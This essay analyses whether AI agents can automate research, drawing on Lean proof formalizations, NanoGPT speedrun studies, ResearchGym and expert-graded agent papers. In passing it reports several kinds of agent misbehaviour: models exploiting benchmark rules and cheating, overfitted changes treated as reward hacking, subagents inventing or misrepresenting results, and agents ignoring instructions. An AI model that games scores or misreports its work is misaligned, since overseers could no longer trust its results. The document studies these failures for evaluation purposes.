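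The finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems. If nothing had checked them, the agents would have needed an error rate of about one theorem in 43,000 to have an even chance of getting them all right, and they were far less accurate than that. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day log, records that on the last day alone, reviewing agents retracted their approval of two false lemmas (intermediate results) after other agents objected. One reviewer had reasoned through an example that it should have computed. On the ninth day an agent found another false statement, and less than three hours later the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

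Lean can reject an attempted proof, but it can't identify the lemma as false. A false lemma has no valid proof, so any theorem that relies on one stays unfinished. Such mistakes waste time but don't make the final result wrong. The agents' reviews were much less dependable than Lean's kernel, but they saved some of that time by catching false statements before anyone tried to prove them.

In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project even though they were using Lean. They forgot what they had already done and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others and what remains to be proved. The agents therefore needed people to improve their scaffold, even with a perfect check on each step.

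Three months later the agents needed less help of this kind. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents with an early version of that model proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many tokens as the first run, and their proof was a seventh as long. They had a shared database instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model.

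The second theorem was the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the proof in Lean, producing 43.1 million lines. The agents began with a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published with the result in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Translating the articles exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial was a problem in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a major component of the proof, and the new proof avoids it by taking a different route. Experts had missed these problems for decades, or at least had not corrected them in print, so an automatic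 check of every step can be much stricter than peer review.

Both of those projects translated known mathematics, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, was new. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Also on 20 November, another mathematician announced a human-written draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, who had shown it to colleagues months before. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that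 mathematicians were still working through the draft four days later.

These cases nearly rule out the idea that length alone makes agents fail. Agents with ordinary error rates can complete projects with tens of thousands of dependent parts if something checks every step. The check doesn't have to be as strict as Lean's. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the kernel of the Linux operating system. That is a demanding test, but passing it doesn't prove that the compiler is free of bugs.

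But the proofs are a weaker test of the reliability limit than their size suggests. An agent can prove a precisely stated lemma without knowing much about the rest of the project, so a large proof divides into many fairly short jobs, while much other research is harder to divide.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Even in mathematics, someone has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is trivially false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though nobody could prove it.

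A valid proof of the wrong statement is more troublesome. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For the classification of finite simple groups, the meaning of the final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect, because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

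A checker also can't supply understanding or judge what is worth proving. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published a 265-page draft explanation of the proof that still rests on thirteen hypotheses the draft doesn't prove. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but don't yet understand why. They had known for more than a century that it was worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, expressed a similar reservation in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version, only what formalization can now do.

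The Riemann proof is better evidence than the other two that agents can contribute new ideas, but the work still involved human judgment. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Nobody has published enough detail to separate Alpöge's contribution from the model's. AI research also has no equivalent of Lean's kernel to check a claim such as "this training method will still help at a hundred times the scale".

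### Choosing among finished attempts

When nobody can check the steps, a laboratory can still run many attempts and keep the good ones. If 5% of attempts succeed, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Running more attempts helps only if someone can identify a successful one, since an attempt picked at random still has a 5% chance of being good.

A real judge makes mistakes in both directions. Let g be the share of results that are good, h the chance that the judge passes a good result, and f the chance that it passes a bad one. Then the share of passed results that are good is

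gh / (gh + (1 − g)f)

If 5% of results are good and the judge passes 80% of good results and 20% of bad ones, only 17% of what passes is good. The table shows what happens, per 100 attempts, when one of these numbers improves.

| Change | Results that pass | Good results among them | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| Twice as many good results (10%) | 26 | 8 | 31% |
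| Judge passes every good result | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| Judge passes only 2% of bad results | 5.9 | 4 | 68% |

The judge's most valuable skill here is rejecting bad work, because good results are rare. With 95 bad results for every 5 good ones, even a modest rate of false passes lets through more bad results than good ones.

Whether a better judge or a better worker helps more depends on whether attempts or full-scale trials are scarce. If attempts are scarce, the better worker helps more, because it yields eight good results per hundred attempts instead of four. If attempts are plentiful but the laboratory can run only ten full-scale trials of whatever passes, the better judge helps more. On average, those ten trials would include 1.7 good results with the original system, 3.1 with the better worker and 6.8 with the better judge, which would need about 170 attempts to fill the ten places. As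 agents make attempts more plentiful but not full-scale trials, judgment probably becomes more valuable.

A stricter judge isn't always hard to build. If the judge is an experiment with noisy scores, cutting the share of bad ideas that pass from 20% to 2%, while still passing 80% of good ones, takes about three times as many runs per idea. If the judge is a person or a model, requiring a result to pass two independent judgments, each as accurate as the original, would raise the share of passing results that are good from 17% to 46%. If both judgments made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 17%.

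### Does research need reliable workers?

One argument against the view that reliability limits automated research is that research can succeed despite many failures. Most experiments yield nothing even when skilled people run them. A failed run wastes some computing time but rarely does lasting harm, and a few large successes make up for the rest. On this argument, an agent that spoils half its experiments would just have to run twice as many.

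This is right about mistakes that make an experiment fail visibly or make a good idea look bad, provided that ideas are plentiful and experiments are cheap. Other mistakes make a bad idea look good, such as a bug that lets test data leak into training, and even a small number of these undoes much of the benefit of good evaluation. If the stricter judge in the table relies on the agent's reported scores, and such mistakes give 5% of the bad ideas a false boost, the rate of false passes rises from 2% to 6.9%, and the share of passed results that are good falls from 68% to 38%.

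The argument also assumes that successes don't depend on each other. If a project needs four findings, each building on the one before, and each accepted finding has a 68% chance of being right, all four are right only 21% of the time. At 17% each, the chance is about one in a thousand. So research can tolerate unreliable workers much better when it is a broad search for separate improvements that are easy to confirm, such as faster kernels, than when it has to accumulate results that nobody has confirmed.

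### A flawless worker and a perfect judge

An agent that carried out every instruction without error, but could not tell which questions or results matter, would still be extremely useful. It could implement any specified method, and when an idea failed, researchers would know that the execution was not at fault. On questions that can be settled by experiments that take little compute, it could try every option and report the scores.

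The agent would do badly on projects that require a series of choices, so people would have to make those choices for it. If each stage offers ten reasonable next moves and only one works, an agent choosing at random has a one in 100,000 chance of making five right choices in a row.

In the opposite case, an erratic worker has a perfect judge. How far they get depends on when the judge can check the work. Suppose the task has 500 steps, the worker gets 1% of steps wrong, and the worker redoes any block of steps the judge rejects.

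| When the judge checks | Average number of steps worked |
|---|---|
| After every step | 505 |
| After every 50 steps | about 830 |
| After every 100 steps | about 1,370 |
| Only at the end | about 76,000 |

With a check after every step, even a worker that gets half its steps wrong finishes a 500-step task after about 1,000 steps on average. With a check only at the end, a worker that gets just 1% of its steps wrong needs about 152 complete attempts on average, or about 23,000 for a task twice as long. So a perfect judge of finished research would still leave much of the reliability limit in place.

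The judge also can't help if the worker never produces the right answer. A large prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, and better judging would not have found a correct proof among them.

The erratic worker with a judge at every step gets further than the flawless worker alone, which seems to favour the evaluation hypothesis. But a judge that could tell after each step whether a research project was still on a promising path would already have most of the abilities of a good researcher. A more realistic judge can assess a result only after the work is done, which makes the comparison much less one-sided. Short attempts would be very productive with such a judge, but long ones would still take a lot of resources.

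Both thought experiments leave out errors that someone notices but nobody repairs. The share c in the error-correction formula is the share of errors the agent notices multiplied by the share of those it fixes. If an agent notices 99% of its errors but fixes only half of those, its chance of completing the 500-step task is 8%, against 95% if it fixes them all. Some repairs need a new idea. Two months into the review of Wiles's first proof, a referee's question exposed a gap, and Wiles took a year to close it, at first alone and then with Richard Taylor. In open-ended research projects, agents have also received criticism of their work and not acted on it. A more accurate critic would not have helped them unless they also became better at using criticism.

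## Research tasks with an automatic score

For some research problems, a program can score any proposed solution, so an agent can find out within minutes whether a change helped. If evaluation were the only obstacle to automation, agents should already do this kind of research at least as well as people. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with 61 human experts on seven such problems in machine-learning engineering. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high at 32.

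Agents in 2026 can work on a scored problem for days. Much of the public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. One track measures training time. The optimizer track counts training steps and mostly limits contestants to changing how the model's weights are initialized and updated.

### One turn of the loop

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 runs of the optimizer track by 18 models. Each run had a machine with eight H200 chips and no internet access, and some lasted more than a week. The agents started from a well-tuned training script that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss of 3.28. They knew a better method existed, but not what it was.

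One experiment by Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, shows how the loop works. The baseline uses an optimizer called Muon, which rescales each weight update to be about equally strong in every direction. It does this by applying a polynomial with three coefficients several times. Kimi K3 calculated that one standard set of coefficients left the strengths between 0.68 and 1.13, when ideally they would all be 1.

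1. Propose a change: a numerical search found coefficients that kept the strengths between 0.9991 and 1.0009.
2. Train: the agent put the new coefficients into the script and trained a model.
3. Read the score: the final loss was 3.28895, compared with 3.28684 for the standard coefficients. Lower is better.
4. Keep or discard: the agent dropped the change, although it was an improvement in theory.

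An agent relying only on its own reasoning would probably have kept the new coefficients. The experiment also took little compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier round on the same track, in which agents did about 10,000 training runs in 14,000 chip-hours. Each run took an average of 1.4 chip-hours, or about ten minutes on an eight-chip machine.

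The agent still has to judge the evidence on these tasks, because the score is noisy. To claim a record in the August study, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose that threshold so that a recipe would pass by luck only about one time in a thousand, which implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If Kimi K3's two runs had used different seeds, two equally good recipes would differ by at least as much as those runs did, in the same direction, about one time in eight. A careful researcher might have repeated the test before giving up on the idea.

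Mistakes don't compound in this loop, because the agent goes back to the last accepted script after each failure. Successful speedrunning therefore shows that an agent can keep working productively for a week, but not that it can complete a week-long project in which every part depends on the one before.

### What separated the models

The latest claimed human record on the optimizer track was 2,600 steps, 690 below the baseline. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed.

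| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

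Fable 5 made just over half of its gains after the first day, so a one-day test would have missed much of what it could do. The comparison with people may slightly understate the agents' performance, because Prime Intellect's acceptance rule was stricter than the competition's and added 40 steps to the baseline. If the stricter rule would also have added 40 steps to the human record, Fable 5 closed 87% of the gap.

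These are also the models' best results. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model typically ended the first day 54 steps apart, or 8% of the whole gap. A laboratory could select runs this way too, since the score makes the better run easy to identify, but a single unattended run would usually do worse than the results in the table.

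Almost every model found the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments and interpreted the results. Weaker models rejected whole families of methods after one run, or blamed an idea for crashes they had caused themselves. Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds and ran eight only when that seemed worthwhile. They also retested old failures when the recipe changed. After Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful alone but useful together, and one late retest of this kind saved 31 steps.

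Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and most of the best results came from those runs. In 42, it also found that losses vary slightly even on the same seed, but much less than between seeds, so it could detect smaller differences by comparing two recipes on one seed.

The gap between models therefore came largely from how well they judged evidence, even though a program supplied the score. This partly supports the evaluation hypothesis, because an agent given an automatic score must still decide how much to trust each result. But the best models had this skill by summer 2026, at least for a problem with quick and plentiful feedback.

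None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, which could not tell whether the set-up or a real limit in the models was the cause. In its earlier round, in May, agents could see other contestants' code. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating a human baseline of 2,990, and GPT-5.5 also beat that baseline. In August, GPT-5.5 worked alone, and its best result was 3,234 steps. It had much less time than in May, but part of the difference is probably that in May it could build on other people's work. The human record also fell from 2,990 to 2,600 steps between the two studies, though some contestants may have used AI.

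### Starting near the frontier

Prime Intellect's agents started far behind the best known recipe, so they could make a lot of progress by rediscovering or adapting published ideas. In July, METR (2026) tested agents on the track that counts training time, starting from a record set in March. Competitors had already cut the time from 45 minutes to 85.56 seconds.

Each of six models had up to $10,000 and five days, with continuous access to 32 H100 chips. METR compared their progress with the cost of human work. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours in total, for a combined speedup of 9.8%. From this and other estimates, METR assumed that people need about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

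METR then defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which agent and human would make equal progress. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the human is. If people gain 1% per $2,500 and an agent's progress levels off at a gain of G per cent, the horizon is about

H ≈ $2,500 × G

Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR equated to one or two human contributions. Their horizons, read from the full cost curves, were $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. At the assumed rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

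The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% gain is assumed to cost humans. If the assumed cost is $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR trusts the ranking of the models more than the dollar amounts. It also thinks its scaffold was inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. But it doubts cheaper experiments would have raised the final speedup much.

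People used far less compute per contribution than an agent did. The two contributors each spent roughly $3,000 to $4,000 on compute and set 25 records between them, or about $300 per record. An agent spent thousands of dollars on experiments to match one or two contributions. The scaffold explains some of the difference, but research taste probably does too. One contributor usually looked for anomalies in the trained weights before forming a hypothesis, while GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings. One contributor said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and both spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

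The two speedrun studies are compatible if agents are much better at recombining known techniques than at inventing new ones. METR's analysis of the human records suggests this difference matters, because original changes took people roughly eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as borrowed ones. In Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, agents had about 2.7 days on one eight-chip machine without internet access. According to Prime Intellect, the agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

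Newer models have probably moved the limit since July. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the best models in METR's test, closed only 8% and 39% of Prime Intellect's gap, well behind Fable 5. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 partly with Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the competition. In November METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its strong performance on that test and information from Anthropic. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

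Testing agents on their own also doesn't measure how much they help a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them speed up a fine-tuning script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on one task. Everyone had AI help, so the figure measures the gain from a better model, not the full effect of using AI.

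### Failures that a score did not prevent

A speedrun agent starts with a working program and can get a score for almost any change, but in other scored research the agent first has to build something complicated. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring scripts. An agent had to invent a method that beat the baseline, which was the strongest of the older methods. It had one graphics chip, 12 hours and $10 for model calls, and it could run the scorer at any time.

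GPT-5 tried each problem three times. It produced a valid score on the main task in 12 of the 15 runs but beat the baseline in only one. On average it completed 26.5% of each problem's subtasks. The successful run, on a method for explaining predictions about time series, exceeded the original paper's score averaged over two measures. It scored 0.589 on one measure, well above the paper's 0.463, but 0.525 on the other, below the baseline's 0.573.

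Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the failures. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10, but the agents spent much of the extra time on retries and did no better.

To test whether the agents lacked ideas, the researchers told GPT-5 the central idea of the withheld method, without code or details. On two of the five problems, the agent built a working version of the method but still scored below the baseline. On another, the method was supposed to generate artificial experience to train a simulated robot. The agent's plan showed that it understood the idea, but its program never generated any data, and the data store was empty at every checkpoint. Its final score was under 2% of the published one.

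Garikaparthi and colleagues concluded that execution was a greater obstacle than ideas. The robot-learning problem supports this, since the agent failed despite having a good idea and an automatic score. But better ideas may also have helped, because runs with the hint averaged 53% of the published scores, compared with 39% for ordinary runs. That difference is uncertain because each problem seems to have had only one main run with the hint, and scores varied widely between runs.

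The agents also missed obvious signs of trouble. One sent more than 55 messages checking on a training job whose log never changed. Another started three jobs in parallel, saw their logs were empty, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. A final score can't prevent such mistakes, because the agent has to notice them before there is anything to score. Evaluation and reliability are hard to separate here, since the agents needed to evaluate their own progress to work reliably.

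Two other systems had similar problems despite having twice the time and money. GPT-5.2-Codex, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, averaged 62% of the published scores, and Opus 4.5, in Claude Code, averaged 24%. All these models are about a year old. More recent agents have completed the engineering for six-day research projects without human help, so failures as basic as an empty data store have probably become rarer.

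Results still vary widely from run to run. *Beyond Final Scores* describes the agents of August 2026 as engineering optimizers more than autonomous researchers. Their strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques, and new methods were rare. Experience from earlier attempts sometimes helped an agent and sometimes misled it. Models with similar final scores also had different weak points, so they may need different improvements to score higher.

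A laboratory with a trustworthy score can cope with this variation by running many attempts and keeping the best, but only if the attempts differ. In ResearchGym, they mostly didn't. One problem was to find a way to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs on it, every method had the same basic design under a different name, so the extra attempts probably added little.

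### How often the score misleads

An agent's best score overstates its progress even if the agent is honest. In METR's speedrun test, all six agents appeared to improve on the starting record. METR then reran each solution at least 40 times and found that the apparent gains of two agents, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were entirely noise.

The main cause is selection, since the luckiest of hundreds of useless variants will look like an improvement. METR told its agents to explore with few runs and confirm promising changes with eight. This is a sensible compromise, but a useless change can still pass by luck. Prime Intellect's strict rule has the same weakness if agents make many claims. If each recipe that just misses the standard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, 100 independent claims for such recipes would produce at least one false record about 10% of the time.

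A real gain can also be worth less than its score suggests. METR asked the competition's maintainer to review the two best agents' changes. Based on this review, about 60% of Opus 4.8's confirmed speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes good enough to accept. The rest came from changes fitted so closely to the exact target loss that they would be unlikely to work elsewhere. Excluding those changes reduces the speedups to about 0.9% and 0.5%, worth around $2,250 and $1,250 of human work at METR's rate. The maintainer called many of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models.

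METR regards the brittle changes as a special case of reward hacking. Unlike tampering with a test, they really do make the model reach the target loss faster, so an automatic check of that loss could not reject them. The maintainer knew what the competition was for and so could reject them.

Outright cheating depends on how well the task's designers protect the score. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, some models exploited the rules, for example by taking advantage of the number of test runs. For the August study, the company fixed the seeds and the verification program, and a separate model audited every run hourly. After hundreds of reports showed no cheating, Prime Intellect stopped the audits and relied on checking the results. One of the models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated often in METR's software tests. This suggests that a secure scorer can prevent much of the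 cheating, though the tasks also differed.

Newer models may also cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating would make scores more trustworthy, but it wouldn't prevent lucky results or narrow gains.

### How much research has this form

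Nobody has measured what share of AI research an automatic score can guide. METR expects that some frontier work is cheap to verify, including making trained models more efficient to run, improving them after their main training, and getting better results from them with prompts and tools. The main training of a large model is much harder to verify, because a full-scale test can cost millions of dollars.

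Agents have already attempted several of the easier kinds of task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists PostTrainBench, in which agents have a fixed time to improve small language models, and a program scores the models on question-answering tests. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping with this kind of work on a smaller model. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher project, parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In a limited comparison, the agents outperformed the human researchers, as measured by the strong model's performance after training. That problem comes from alignment research, so tasks with an automatic score aren't limited to making models faster or more capable.

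Optimists argue that optimizing such scores could take AI a long way, because much progress consists of small, measurable gains. METR (2026) found that 36 contributors had made the speedrun 31 times faster through 77 successive records. Later in that history, contributors cut the remaining time by 57%, and no single change accounted for more than 8%. The competition also produced Muon, which developers have since adopted widely, so work on a small scored problem can matter elsewhere. Agents can also improve their own tools this way. In the AIDE2 project, an automated process changed a research agent's tools and instructions and kept the changes that scored better on separate benchmarks.

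Pessimists argue that someone still has to decide what to measure, and that agents soon run out of gains they know how to find. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* argues that some parts of research can't be done by improving a metric step by step, such as choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognizing when to start again. METR explains the diminishing gains by saying that agents can make only some kinds of improvement. Once an agent has made those, running it again adds little, even if the first $1,000 spent on it achieved more than a person could have for the same money.

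Scored research could speed up a company's progress considerably even though, as the pessimists say, a score doesn't choose the problem. People can choose the problems and write the scores, and agents can work on many of them at once. How much this helps depends on how quickly the returns from spending more on agents diminish. In METR's test, the newer models kept finding improvements after thousands of dollars of spending, while the older ones stopped almost immediately. If future agents' returns diminish no faster than people's, there will no longer be a level of spending above which people are the better value. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, the work would count as automated by many definitions. For work that has no score, someone would have to judge the results before agents and people could be compared this way.

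## Open-ended research projects graded by experts

When no program can score a piece of research, an expert has to read it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others, introduces a test of this kind, called a shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question. In August 2026 the team published results for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

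### Two questions, six days

The first paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, is about language models' personas, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. It needed a method for shifting chosen traits, evidence about whether the traits are independent, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained.

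The second paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, is about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model's accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such a drop without knowing the right answers for the new data. To be useful, the alarm had to ignore the many harmless changes in data, such as a change of units. The method also had to exploit something specific to this type of model.

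Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 of model credits, GPUs, a Linux machine and full web access. The agents could check their remaining time and budget and delegate work to subagents. One subagent reviewed the finished paper as a referee would, seeing only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI review services.

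People stepped in three times. They repaired a scaffold bug that crashed sessions, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their nearly unreadable papers. They gave the extension because both agents had handed in drafts that the agents' own reviews rated "weak reject", with lists of what they would do with more time.

### The grades

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
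| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methodological choices "bizarre". Nguyen objected that the TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The agent also built an alarm that used only the model's predictions. The alarm beat two established methods on artificial data, but on real changes in data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

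The agents did far better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and by how smoothly the agents used hundreds of hours of chip time. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught the error each time. They found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their initial claims, which would have been easier to publish, when the evidence contradicted them.

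Twelve collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical trouble expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. The median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%.

### Five failures and the two limits

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. Two are fairly clear failures of judgment, two look more like unreliability, and one is hard to classify.

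The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. The personas agent studied five traits it had picked by hand, and the TabPFN agent mostly tested artificial changes to its data. Both rejected promising hypotheses after experiments that were too small to be conclusive. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of working, and a small experiment detects a working idea only 30% of the time and wrongly favours a useless one 5% of the time. A negative result then lowers the chance that the idea works only to 24%. An experiment that detected working ideas 80% of the time would have lowered it to 8%. The agents treated weak negative results as if they were strong evidence. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, so rejecting these left them with the least interesting ones.

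The agents also failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never looked for a seventh. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. Both agents reran experiments and added checks when a reviewer asked for them, but neither abandoned its project and started again.

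The agents' lack of creative problem solving is the failure that is hard to classify. The graders thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But once those had failed, the agents didn't reframe the question or design a stronger test, as they needed to. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". This isn't a slip, and it isn't obviously a failure of evaluation either, because someone can know that a result is weak and still have no better idea.

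Poor use of time and money is more naturally a reliability problem than an evaluation problem, since a simple program can detect an unspent budget. The personas agent used just over a third of its model credits, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but the researchers suspect that agents underestimate how much they can do in an hour because they learned from records of human work.

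The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early in a run and later ignores it. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. After the first gave some positive results, the agent dropped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. Each agent had one paid credit for the best of the outside review services, but only one agent used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS could have rejected them unread for exceeding its nine-page limit. A likely cause is that scaffolds condense the record of a long run to make room for new material, which can lose instructions.

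A repeat of the TabPFN project gives some idea of how much the unused budgets mattered. The team ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with an outer loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. Before each restart, another copy of the model reviewed the draft. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found a dataset with a real change in it, which the first agent had mostly done without, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

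So spending the money didn't make up for the paper's flaws, though this agent managed its budget badly in a different way. The graders' main objections to the first two papers were also about the choice of data and the reasoning, which more experiments of the same kind would not have fixed. If the agents had followed their instructions perfectly, the page count would have been right and the personas agent would have explored for longer. Exploring for longer might have helped, but the TabPFN agent explored into its second day and got the lower grade. In these runs, poor judgment seems to have limited the agents more than failures to follow instructions did.

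### Criticism the agents did not use

One finding fits neither hypothesis well. When the agents reviewed their own work, they never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made.

| Human grader's objection | The agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| The five main traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
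| The measure of a trait may be circular | A fixed list of words may not tell wordiness from topic |
| A few failed signals don't show that no signal works | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish this |
| The paper adds little to earlier work | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

The agents answered by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. By the end the papers were more honest but no more interesting.

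A checker found the main faults and little changed, which is evidence against evaluation being the main limit if evaluation means only finding faults. But judging research also requires deciding how much each fault matters. The reviews listed fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside services, which had recommended accepting early drafts. An agent deciding whether to start over must also estimate how good a new paper would be, and it can't learn that from a review of the current draft. The evaluation hypothesis is consistent with this case if "evaluation" includes judging the prospects of work that nobody has done, which is a large part of what people mean by research taste.

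The reviews may also have been worse than they look. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Most of the verdicts were "weak reject", which is milder than either grader's verdict. A harsher one might have persuaded an agent to start again.

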